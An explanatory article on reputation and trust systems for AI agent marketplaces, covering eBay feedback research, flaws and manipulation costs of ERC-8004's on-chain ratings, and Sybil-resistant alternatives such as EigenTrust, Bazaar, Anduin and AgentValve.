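An agent that only buys has no score to protect and no need to spare anyone's feelings, so it can complain freely. An operator whose agent buys and sells under one identity does have a score to protect, like the 65% of eBay traders who had both bought and sold. A provider could also search the ledger for buyers who leave low ratings and refuse to serve them. A public ledger can still support hidden ratings if each side first posts a hash of its rating and reveals the rating itself later. In the laboratory,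 participation fell when ratings were hidden, but this should matter less for agents because an operator can program its agent to rate every job.

Rules for withdrawing ratings can reintroduce retaliation. eBay let buyers and sellers withdraw feedback by mutual consent, which gave a seller a reason to post an unfair negative rating and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, found in the laboratory that letting each side withdraw its own rating without the other's consent reduced this gaming and increased cooperation. ERC-8004 already works this way, although a provider could still pay an unhappy buyer to revoke a rating.

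### What the scale measures

Hiding each side's rating until the other has given its own does not keep ratings honest for long. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market that hides ratings this way, where people hire programmers, designers and typists. The share of contracts with five stars still rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Filippas and colleagues tested whether ratings had risen because workers improved. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. Comments became warmer, but ratings rose much faster, and more than half of the increase in ratings was inflation. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

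For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating. Private ratings gradually fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. When the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers could not tell which employer had given which rating, the private ratings immediately began to rise.

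Since the workers could not retaliate against any particular employer, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were unwilling to damage a worker's prospects. As high scores become normal, a three-star rating does more harm, so fewer people give one, which makes each remaining three-star rating more harmful still. The consequences that make ratings useful also lead people to inflate them.

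Language models may have learned some of human raters' leniency from human writing and human approval, even though software has no obvious reason for pity. Experiments with AI traders could test this. Buyers that run on different models may also give four stars for different levels of quality, and a model update could suddenly change a buyer's standards without anybody noticing.

A scale with units avoids part of the problem. With ERC-8004's tags, a buyer can report a response time of 340 milliseconds or 46 tests passed out of 50 instead of an impression. A buyer can lie about these figures, but the units will mean the same thing in 2030 as they do now. Finer scales also help. Bolton and colleagues collapsed their five-point ratings into three and found that the finer scale and the freedom from retaliation had each made the ratings more informative.

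To use the beta formula, a designer also has to define a success. On an inflated scale, counting four stars as a success would include ratings from the 28.4% of employers who never wanted to hire the worker again.

### How long a rating counts

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) reports that, in a panel of eBay seller histories, a seller's weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8% after a first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Complaints had no effect in the postcard experiment, but the dealer's service there never varied. A real seller's first complaint may come just as the seller has begun to neglect customers, so poor service could account for some of the lost sales. Sellers may also try less hard once they have lost a perfect record.

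Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than over their lifetimes. Some were presumably cheating buyers because they would no longer need a good reputation. A lifetime average is slow to reveal this, since a seller with 1,000 good sales can cheat ten buyers in a row and still show a 99% positive rating.

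Recent ratings should therefore count more, and marketplaces have tended to move in that direction. eBay's detailed ratings expire after twelve months, and the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied displays a six-month score more prominently than the lifetime one. In a theoretical model of sellers tempted to slack, Dellarocas found that counting recent positive and negative ratings was enough to sustain effort, and that covering more ratings or publishing the full history worked no better.

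A buyer who wants to judge a provider's skill, rather than its current effort, learns more from a longer record. Suppose each new job reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. A flawless record then never counts for more than ten jobs, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and the beta score can never rise above 11/12, or about 0.917. No provider could reach the 0.957 that the coding job requires unless the weights shrank by less than about 4.8% per job, and the buyer would then take longer to notice a decline.

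Ratings given before an operator replaced its agent's model may deserve almost no weight. A market could drop older ratings whenever the declared model changes, but that gives operators a reason not to declare the change.

Old ratings can also mislead because they come from small jobs. The labour market weights each score by the value of the contract, so 1,000 one-cent lookups together count one-twentieth as much as one $200 repair. This makes reputation milking harder, but it doesn't stop an operator from staging $200 jobs and getting the money back.

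### Buyers who leave no rating

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis examined what missing ratings mean in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015). The median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%, so the published score barely distinguished one seller from another. They suspected that many dissatisfied buyers left no rating, either to avoid trouble or because eBay's guarantee had already refunded them. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so that unrated sales lowered the score, and got an average of about 64%.

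Two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one sold to 110 buyers and the other to 200. The usual percentage, positive ratings divided by all ratings, is 99% for both. Dividing by all buyers, including those who left no rating, gives 90% for the first seller and 49.5% for the second.

Buyers whose seller scored low on the new measure were less likely to come back to eBay, as if they blamed the site for the bad purchase. Nosko and Tadelis then had eBay's search results favour high-scoring sellers for a random group of buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return. eBay didn't show anyone the measure, which may be part of why it worked, since a seller who knew about it could have pestered every buyer for a rating.

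Buyers may still be able to judge sellers from biased ratings if they understand the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and estimated that a buyer could identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy after 25 transactions. That accuracy depends on knowing how people decide whether to rate. Researchers took years to work this out for eBay, and nobody can yet know it for agents.

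A marketplace for agents should be able to prevent most missing ratings, for example by asking for a rating as part of releasing the escrow. If recording a rating costs about as much as recording a payment, roughly a quarter of a cent, the cost is negligible on a $200 repair but adds 25% to the price of a one-cent lookup. Lookup buyers would therefore do better to post one summary for every few hundred calls.

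Copying Nosko and Tadelis's measure into an open market would be a mistake. They could count unrated sales against a seller because an eBay purchase cost real money and effort. In a market of AI agents, a rival could buy 100 one-cent lookups from a competitor with 99 positive ratings in 100 sales, rate none of them, and cut the competitor's score from 99% to 49.5% for a dollar.

### What a buyer's agent is able to judge

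An eBay buyer could at least inspect the item when it arrived. An agent that buys an exchange rate can check it even more easily and post an accurate rating within a second. Honest ratings, full participation and a well-chosen rating scale are most useful for purchases that are this easy to check, though each purchase puts only a penny at risk.

The repair is a credence service, so even honest ratings can mislead because buyers often can't tell whether the work was done well. Suppose a coding agent leaves a serious hidden flaw in 10% of its jobs, buyers' tests catch one flaw in five, and every buyer truthfully rates every job. After 100 jobs, the provider can expect 98 good ratings and a beta score of 0.971, above the 0.957 at which the repair looks worth $200. At the true failure rate, a buyer should pay at most $70, so each buyer who trusts the score and pays $200 loses $130 on average.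 More ratings of the same kind would make the score look more certain without correcting it.

Platforms could correct some of this by letting buyers revise a rating months later, but only if a flaw has been found by then and the buyer's agent is still running. They could also give more weight to ratings based on a stated check, such as an independent security review, than to ratings based only on whether the page loaded. These checks cost money, though, and individual buyers have little reason to spend it for the benefit of later buyers.

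## Checking whether a published agent score means anything

A buyer's agent usually sees a published score, such as 92 for a coding agent, rather than individual ratings. It has to decide whether that score helps predict how well the next repair will go. The most thorough evidence on such scores comes from Xiong and colleagues, who collected every identity and reputation event that ERC-8004's contracts recorded on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the files linked from those events, the transaction fees and the related x402 payments. The data include 155,300 pieces of feedback on 34,461 registered agents.

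The researchers asked whether the ratings share a scale, whether a single rating can move the average, whether a transaction took place, and whether manipulation costs more than it gains. A buyer can ask the same questions about any marketplace that publishes its ratings.

### How feedback becomes a score

The reputation contract stores each reviewer's rating and tags but no overall score. To get one, a program calls the function getSummary with a list of reviewers and, optionally, tags to filter by. The function returns the plain average of the matching ratings, excluding any that reviewers have revoked. Two marketplaces that supply different lists of reviewers can therefore publish different scores for the same agent.

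Before looking at the score, a buyer should check that the agent has a service. At most 15% of registrations on any of the three chains had a valid file that listed one. Xiong and colleagues checked only that the file declared these services, although the paper's abstract calls them live. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a file. A buyer's agent can rule out such entries in seconds by fetching the file and calling the service.

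### Ratings on different scales

ERC-8004 lets reviewers measure whatever they like. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a page of developer documentation, lists tags for quality out of 100, uptime as a percentage, response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars. Its examples include a quality rating of 87, uptime of 99.77% and a response time of 560 milliseconds. Averaging those three numbers gives 249. If the agent improved its response time to 200 milliseconds, its average would fall to 129.

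Averaging ratings under a single tag helps only if reviewers use the tag in the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet at least a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100, so the average of 36.5 describes neither group. SATI's guide has catalogues convert five stars to 100, but the contract does not enforce this, so a plain 5 posted for excellent work looks like 5 out of 100.

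Some services try to filter out unusable ratings. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* counts only ratings under an approved list of tags and ignores values outside 0 to 100. But its list includes response time. If reviewers post milliseconds, as the guide suggests, an agent that answers in 95 milliseconds gets a higher score than one that answers in 40, and a response time of 560 milliseconds is ignored.

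Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents that declared registrations on two chains. If the scores measured something general about an agent, agents with higher scores on one chain should tend to have higher scores on the other. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. Reviewers on the two chains favour different tags, such as "personality" on one and "contractrisk" on the other, so they may have been measuring different things.

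The researchers recommend a public list where programs can look up each tag's unit, its permitted range and whether higher is better. Without one, a buyer's agent can at least read the individual ratings under a tag before averaging them. If some cluster around 4 and others around 90, the average is useless.

### Moving an average with one rating

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and an attacker wants the average to be τ. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating, *v*, the average is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives the rating that the attacker needs:

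*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

With nine ratings averaging 80 and a target of 90, *v* is 10 × 90 − 9 × 80 = 180. The contract accepts this rating because the only limit on a rating's size is 10³⁸. Having many honest ratings does not prevent the attack, since the attacker can post a larger number to offset them. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero.

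Capping ratings at 100 stops this trick, but then the attacker can post several maximum ratings. If the cap is *c*, the number needed is

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(*c* − τ), rounded up.

For the same agent, reaching a score of 90 takes *k* = 9 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 9 ratings, and reaching 95 would take 27. The attacker can post them all from one account, because the contract lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

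Most agents have so few ratings that their scores are easier to inflate than this one's. Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to tags that seemed to use a 0 to 100 scale. On each chain, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

A cap also leaves high scores open to attack by rivals. If nine ratings average 95, a single zero lowers the average to 85.5, and the agent needs five ratings of 100 to get back above 90. A buyer's agent can test for this by removing the most extreme rating, then all the ratings from the most active reviewer, and checking whether its decision changes. A few extreme ratings affect a median less than an average, but fake ratings can still determine the median once they outnumber honest ones.

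### Evidence of a purchase

Few reviewers attach the optional proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of feedback on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all feedback on BNB Smart Chain included neither a payment reference nor anything identifying the task.

Reviewers might have bought something without recording it, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This test is lenient, because it counts a payment to one agent as support for a rating of another.

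A rating can still be honest without a payment. A monitoring service doesn't have to buy anything to test whether a data provider responds, and SATI's guide encourages such services to publish what they find. A missing payment matters more for a rating of a $200 repair, because only someone who commissioned the repair could know much about its quality.

A payment reference does little to make feedback more trustworthy either. The contract does not check the reference, so a reviewer can enter anything. On Base, 770 pieces of feedback included one, and 668 of these pointed to real payments into one shared escrow contract. Yet reviewers who shared a source of funds with other reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback with payment references, the same proportion as for feedback without any evidence.

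A better check is whether the reviewer paid the agent's declared wallet before the date of the rating. This can work for the exchange-rate lookup, as long as no other agent uses the same wallet. It fails for a repair paid through that escrow contract, which pools everyone's money and pays providers at addresses other than the wallets they declare in ERC-8004. Purchases are therefore hardest to confirm for the larger jobs that need escrow. Even when a payment is confirmed, an operator may have paid itself.

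### What a fake score costs

The attack cost of a score is the least an attacker must spend to move it to a chosen result. In ERC-8004, the attacker pays only transaction fees, since reviewers put down no deposit. For the median agent, which needs one rating to reach 90, Xiong and colleagues put the cost at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

Promoting the agent that needs nine capped ratings would cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and 2.4 cents on Base. A provider that skips the work on one $200 repair saves $150, about 300 times the Ethereum cost. Even a seller of one-cent lookups would recover the Base cost with three extra sales. The score fails this test for both kinds of purchase, with or without a cap.

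The researchers compared the cost of an attack with the x402 income of agents on Base whose payments they could identify. The median income was $0.70, 259 times that cost. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. An attacker gains nothing from a fake score if buyers ignore it, but could gain far more than $0.70 if it leads to a job with access to a company's server. The study did not measure whether anyone had lost money because of manipulated scores.

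Xiong and colleagues suggest raising the cost of manipulating ratings by making reviewers post a deposit they can lose in a dispute, or by weighting ratings by settled payments.

### Tracing reviewers to a first funder

To flag reviewers who share a source of funds, the researchers traced each reviewer's funding trail past the first funder, account by account, back to a starting point. They also matched trails that crossed from one blockchain to another.

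| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score where some ratings remained | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

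A shared first funder suggests common control but does not prove it. When customers withdraw coins from an exchange to new accounts, the exchange becomes the first funder of all those accounts. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts but describe no such exception for exchanges, which often pay out from ordinary accounts. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be strangers who use the same exchange.

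The method can also miss groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract, so the main rule did not cover them. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group by tracing the operator behind the contract. The accounts' identical behaviour is much stronger evidence of common control than the funding alone.

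Accounts under common control were not necessarily praising their operators' own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder's 20 accounts wrote about three-quarters of all the feedback, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. Removing flagged feedback on that chain tended to raise the remaining scores. This looks more like a program working through a list than a campaign to promote anyone, though buyers can learn just as little about quality from such ratings as from self-promotion.

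Ethereum's flagged feedback is more consistent with self-promotion. Buyers there would be most likely to consider rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, and 81% of these agents had flagged feedback. Among those that still had ratings after the flagged feedback was removed, the median score fell by 15.9 points.

An agent left without ratings is not necessarily bad. The buyer should treat it as a newcomer, which means scoring it 0.5 under the beta formula with a uniform prior and not hiring it for the $200 repair. Even if the tracing were wrong about many reviewers, the published scores would still be unreliable, because the ratings mix different scales, the average can be moved, and evidence of purchases is missing.

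### What Ethereum alone would have shown

Xiong and colleagues say that earlier studies covered only Ethereum, including Mafrur and Khusumanegara's *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), on the operational readiness of ERC-8004 agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count on an Ethereum research forum that ran to 9 June 2026, found that 95.19% of agents had no reviewers and that most of the rest had exactly one. Xiong and colleagues' figures for Ethereum are almost identical, with about 95.2% of agents having no rating.

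On Base, by contrast, about 56% of registered agents had ratings, and nearly all of those agents had ratings from flagged reviewers. Someone who studied only Ethereum would conclude that the registry's problem was a shortage of feedback, which Base did not have. A buyer who took the amount of feedback on Base as a sign of reliability would have been worse off than one who found no feedback.

### What the designers intended

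The ERC-8004 specification on Ethereum warns callers to filter summaries by reviewer, and the current contract rejects any summary request without a list of reviewers. The standard has never presented the raw average as a trust score. The news site CryptoSlate described the system as closer to a "shared event rail" from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can calculate their own scores.

This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not help a buyer who sees the average elsewhere. The contract also lists everyone who has rated an agent, so a carelessly written program can pass the whole list back and get an unfiltered average. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, part of another technical standard, collects each agent's average score and number of ratings from ERC-8004. A buyer who sees a score built on such data may not know whose ratings it includes.

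Filtering works well when the buyer already knows a reliable reviewer. For the lookup, the company's agent could request only reports that come from a monitoring firm it trusts and are tagged as measuring whether a service responds. These reports would use the same scale, and strangers could not affect them. An attacker would have to corrupt the firm or steal its key. The coding job needs a reviewer whose judgement of code the company trusts. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to identify such reviewers did not yet exist.

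### Rule changes before and since the study

Earlier drafts of the standard had stricter feedback rules. In the first, from August 2025, when a provider accepted a job, it authorised the buyer to leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum still required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live dropped both requirements.

With authorisation, a rival would have needed the provider to accept a job before it could post a zero. But a provider could still have authorised its own fake customers, and it could decide who was able to criticise it. One of the designers explained on Ethereum's forum that they had made authorisations irrevocable because providers would otherwise have revoked them after every bad review. Open feedback lets dissatisfied buyers post reviews, but it lets everyone else post them too. The limit of 100 was simpler, and restoring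 a range for each tag would block the single rating of 180 without stopping anyone from leaving feedback.

The validation registry was still missing in mid-2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it in April 2026 as running only on test networks while a working group finished the rules for hardware attestation. In July, 0G Labs (2026), which runs another blockchain, announced that its network had been added to the official ERC-8004 code repository on 11 June, with only the identity and reputation contracts. The company reported no change to the feedback rules.

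Developers on Ethereum's forum have proposed extensions to the validation registry, including one for jobs with several validators. The registry's design lets a validator answer with any number from 0 to 100, which could bring back the problem of mixed scales. One developer who runs a validator wants to use the number to give an opinion on whether an agent should take an action, with 78 meaning "caution", for example. Another validator might use 78 to mean that a repair passed 78% of its tests, so the developer proposed standard tags that separate judgements from checks that rerun the work.

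Registrations have continued to grow. Jin and Chen (2026) analysed 386,665 ERC-8004 identities in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues, though the two studies may not cover the same chains. According to documentation for Ethereum's standard, the reputation contract is upgradeable, so its rules can change while its address stays the same. A buyer's agent that relies on these scores should check the current rules as well as the ratings.

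## Calculating ratings that fake accounts cannot cheaply inflate

ERC-8004's average gives every account the same weight, so an attacker can buy influence for the price of a transaction fee. Weighting each rating by the reviewer's reputation would give new accounts little influence, but fake accounts can still raise one another's reputations. To prevent this, the calculation has to start from accounts that someone already has reason to trust and derive every other account's weight from theirs.

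### Passing trust outwards from a few seeds

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a calculation of this kind for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off broken or fake files as real ones. Each member *i* counts its good downloads from member *j*, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative total with zero. Dividing this total by the sum of all of *i*'s totals gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Because a member's shares always add up to 1, it can't gain extra influence by posting an enormous rating, which would skew ERC-8004's average.

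The designers also choose a few members as seeds, such as the first people to join. The algorithm then repeatedly updates every member's trust score *t* by the rule

new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + ... + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *ap*ᵢ.

The long sum is the trust that all *n* members pass to member *i*, each in proportion to its own score. The last term returns a fixed share *a* of all trust to the seeds in every round. The value of *p*ᵢ is 1 divided by the number of seeds if *i* is a seed, and 0 otherwise. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

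A little algebra shows what the seeds do. Suppose the members of a fake group trust only one another, and honest members pass 1% of their trust to the group in each round because some of its files were good. Once the scores settle, the group's share *M* of all trust satisfies

*M* = (1 − *a*)[*M* + 0.01(1 − *M*)].

Without seeds, *a* is 0 and the only solution is *M* = 1. Trust enters the group and never leaves, so the group ends up with all of it. If *a* is 0.1, the group gets about 8.3% of the trust. The number of fake accounts does not appear in the equation, so creating more of them does not increase the group's share.

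Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of members served only fake files and vouched for one another. Without a reputation system, about 87% of downloads were fake. With EigenTrust, about 10% were, mostly because honest members sometimes shared bad files by mistake.

Attackers did better when they served good files half the time, getting fakes into 28% of downloads. When some accounts served only good files and passed the trust they earned to accounts that served only fakes, the group needed about 400 good uploads to spread 5,000 fakes. It needed more than 1,000 when every account served both.

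EigenTrust also sends 10% of downloads to members with no reputation, so that honest newcomers get a chance to earn one. An attacker who keeps creating accounts can take nearly all of that 10%, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend charging something for each new identity.

The EigenTrust paper also concedes that the method does not address a member that sends a virus with every hundredth file. A coding agent could do 99 sound repairs and steal passwords during the next one, and its customers' totals would fall only from 99 to 98. The scores are also relative, so two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both mediocre. A buyer therefore cannot compare either score with the 0.957 chance of good work that the $200 repair requires.

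### Why a formula cannot treat all accounts alike

Other formulas need a trusted starting point too. A reputation formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which account is which. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that any symmetric system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks, as Traupman puts it in a paper on peer-to-peer markets.

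In a market of 50 accounts with one top-rated provider, an attacker can open 50 more accounts and have them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The copy of the top-rated provider then has the same ratings as the original, from reviewers with the same records. A symmetric formula must give both the same score, because the two halves of the market differ only in their account names.

On a public ledger, an attacker can see which pattern to copy. Duplicating all 155,300 pieces of feedback that Xiong and colleagues collected would cost about $420 at the fees they found on Base, plus the cost of registering the agents.

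A plain average and EigenTrust without its seeds are both symmetric. Seeds break the symmetry because an attacker's copy of a seed does not count as a seed. Starting the calculation from the buyer also breaks it, since an attacker cannot create payments or ratings from the buyer. However, not every asymmetric formula is safe. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note that Cheng and Friedman proved certain asymmetric formulas Sybil-proof, and they propose stricter requirements.

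### Measuring trust as a flow

If the calculation starts from the buyer, two buyers can get different ratings for the same provider. One way to calculate such a rating is to treat each trust relationship as a pipe with a capacity in dollars. The maximum flow from one agent to another is the most that can pass between them through all the pipes. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the two agents. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the cut with the lowest total capacity.

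*AgentValve* illustrates this with two honest agents, A and C, and an attacker who controls several accounts. Only two pipes, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents to the attacker's accounts. The attacker can add accounts and connect them with pipes of capacity 1,000, but the total flow from the honest agents to the attacker's accounts still cannot exceed 20. The limit for a single buyer may be lower. For example, if one of the two pipes starts at A and the other at C, and the pipe from A to C has a capacity of 5, at most 15 can flow from A to the attacker.

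In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove used maximum flow to protect buyers in online marketplaces. Their system, Bazaar, builds its network from past successful transactions. Before a sale, it calculates the flow between buyer and seller and classes the sale as risky if the flow is smaller than the price. During the sale, it sets aside capacity equal to the price, which it removes permanently if the buyer reports fraud. A cheat who returns under a new name has no connections. Trades among fake accounts don't increase the flow to honest buyers, because that flow is limited by the links between the fake accounts and the rest of the network.

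Bazaar gives a yes or no for one proposed sale. A buyer's agent that has to choose among hundreds of strangers needs a ranking.

### Three ratings from the payment record

Anduin, published in November 2026, ranks providers using only payments already on the ledger, so it needs no reviews, deposits or identity checks. Ramji and colleagues developed it at Circle, the company that issues USDC.

Anduin's network has buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each link records how many dollars a buyer has paid a provider in the last 90 days, and an agent that both buys and sells appears once on each side. To rate a provider that the company has never used, Anduin looks for routes of three links, much as a shop recommends what its other customers bought. Each route runs from the company to a provider it has paid, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the provider being rated.

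Suppose the company has paid $4 to an exchange-rate seller. Another customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a coding agent. A third buyer has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues calculate three ratings for the coding agent from these payments.

The maximum-flow rating is 4 because all the flow must first pass through the company's own $4 link, even though the two other customers could carry $9 between them.

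The summed rating treats each customer as if it had the company's whole link to itself. The larger customer contributes 4, limited by the company's link, and the smaller one contributes 1, for a total of 5.

The amplified rating multiplies the company's link by the number of customers who have paid both the seller and the candidate. Two customers have paid both, so the link grows to $8, which the customers can share in any proportion, and the rating is 8.

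The second and third ratings exist because the first produces too many ties. The company's own spending limits how high the first rating can go, and every well-connected candidate reaches that limit. In the researchers' test, 78% of buyers had candidates with tied scores.

All three ratings have the same protection against fake accounts. Suppose the coding agent is a fraud with no honest customers. Every route to it must pass through buyer accounts that the attacker controls, and each of those accounts must have paid a provider that the company uses. These payments form a cut, so if they add up to *m* dollars, none of the three ratings can exceed *m*, however many accounts the attacker creates.

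The attacker keeps the money that fake buyers pay to its own coding agent, but the *m* dollars go to honest providers. The attacker receives the data it paid for, so the attack costs less for a firm that needs exchange rates anyway.

### Accuracy and attack cost together

A rating that never changes cannot be manipulated but is useless, so Ramji and colleagues measured accuracy and attack cost on the same data. They calculated each rating from records up to 21 June 2026, then checked how often it ranked first the new provider that a buyer later paid. In the next 30 days, only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid an established provider they had not paid before. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers each.

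The researchers then added a fraudulent provider to the record and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to bring it to the top of all 813 lists, or into the top 25.

| Rating | What it measures | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | Activity from all buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-customer spending | Dollars from buyers who share a provider with this one | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
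| Collaborative filtering | Number of such buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | Flow limited by the buyer's own spending | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | Flow through each co-customer separately | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | Flow with the buyer's links enlarged | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is nearly as accurate as collaborative filtering, the standard method behind shopping recommendations. It costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent. A version that uses the logarithm of spending predicted slightly better, at 23.6%, but Ramji and colleagues don't give an attack cost for it.

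Raw usage predicts badly, and faking enough of it to reach the top 25 costs only $310. It looks safest in the column for first place because passing the busiest provider would take 12.8 million fake payments. The amplified rating's advantage also shrinks further down the list, where manipulating it to reach the top 25 costs about 11 times as much as manipulating collaborative filtering. A buyer's agent that considers 25 candidates and hires the cheapest would be much easier for an attacker to reach than one that hires the first.

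Individual buyers are also much cheaper to capture than the total of $8,259 suggests. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, almost a third of all spending, and an attacker could capture first place on its list for $291. That is far more than the $1.86 it would have cost under collaborative filtering, but a fraudulent repairer would recover the $291 by taking payment for two $200 jobs and doing neither. Capturing the 79 biggest spenders costs $5,490 in total, and capturing the other 734 buyers adds $2,769, or less than $4 each.

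The cost of attacking Anduin depends on what a buyer has already spent, not on what it is about to buy. If the company has bought 1,000 exchange rates for a total of $10, no candidate can have a maximum-flow rating above 10. An attacker who spends $10 in the right places can then match the best honest candidate and compete for a repair that puts $2,000 at risk.

### What payments leave out

In this test, a prediction counts as correct if the buyer paid the provider, whether or not the work was good. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, and the ledger doesn't show whether a buyer who paid once was satisfied or cheated.

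Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues weighted each link by the number of days on which the buyer had paid, the amplified rating's accuracy rose to 25.5%, the best result of any version. An attacker can fake a day of custom for only a fee, but also has to wait a day. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the cost comparison because they could not convert the wait into money. Weighting by days should work better for exchange rates, which a company buys daily, than for payment-page repairs.

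Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself, but not payments within the clusters of linked addresses that Ling and colleagues traced. In some of the cases where Anduin correctly predicted the next payment, an operator may therefore have been paying another of its own accounts.

Anduin can't give ratings to a buyer that has never paid anyone, because the buyer has no links to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of vetted providers. A new provider has no rating for a buyer until it is paid by someone who has also paid one of that buyer's providers. Even among the 813 active buyers, 9.3% next chose a provider that no chain of payments connected to them. Anduin also mixes together the histories of agents that pay from the same wallet.

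The spending limit rests on two assumptions that rule out a provider that serves well and then cheats. One is that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudulent provider. Ramji and colleagues argue that any such payment would reflect genuine service. But a provider planning one large theft would willingly provide genuine service first, and its honest customers would then raise its rating at no cost to it.

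The other assumption is that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. Suppose an exchange-rate seller has honestly earned $100 from the company, and its operator opens a coding service under another address. The operator creates ten buyer accounts and uses each in turn to pay the same $100 to the exchange-rate service and then to the coding service. This takes about 40 transfers, which would cost around ten cents on Base. The coding service's summed and amplified ratings both reach 1,000. The maximum-flow rating is the least accurate of the three but best resists a supplier that turns dishonest, stopping at 100 here because the company's own link still limits it.

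### Reserving trust for each payment

*AgentValve*, from October 2026, applies Bazaar's approach to agents and determines how much a buyer can safely pay a provider, rather than ranking providers. Each link in its network records how much one agent trusts another, in dollars. A smart contract allows a payment only if the trust along one or more routes from buyer to provider covers the full price.

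Suppose the company trusts a software supplier with $300, and the supplier trusts the coding agent with $200. The contract can approve the $200 repair along this route. In a single step, it pays the coding agent and reserves $200 on each link, so nobody else can use the same trust until the outcome is known.

If the company then posts positive feedback, the contract releases the reservation and adds a direct link of $200 from the company to the coding agent. Neutral feedback only releases the reservation. Negative feedback permanently removes $200 from both links, so it also lowers the company's trust in the supplier that led it to the bad provider. If the company posts nothing before a deadline, the contract treats that as neutral feedback.

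A payment from an honest buyer to any of an attacker's accounts must cross a link from an honest agent into the attacker's group. Honest buyers therefore cannot have more at risk at one time than the total capacity of those links. This limit also holds for a provider that serves well before it cheats. A provider that answers 1,000 one-cent lookups correctly earns $10 of direct trust from the company, which does not cover a $200 repair.

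Trust in AgentValve starts with a set of agents called TrustRoots. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee, and a root extends trust of the same amount to it. An attacker who pays $200 for trust and then takes $200 from a buyer therefore gains nothing.

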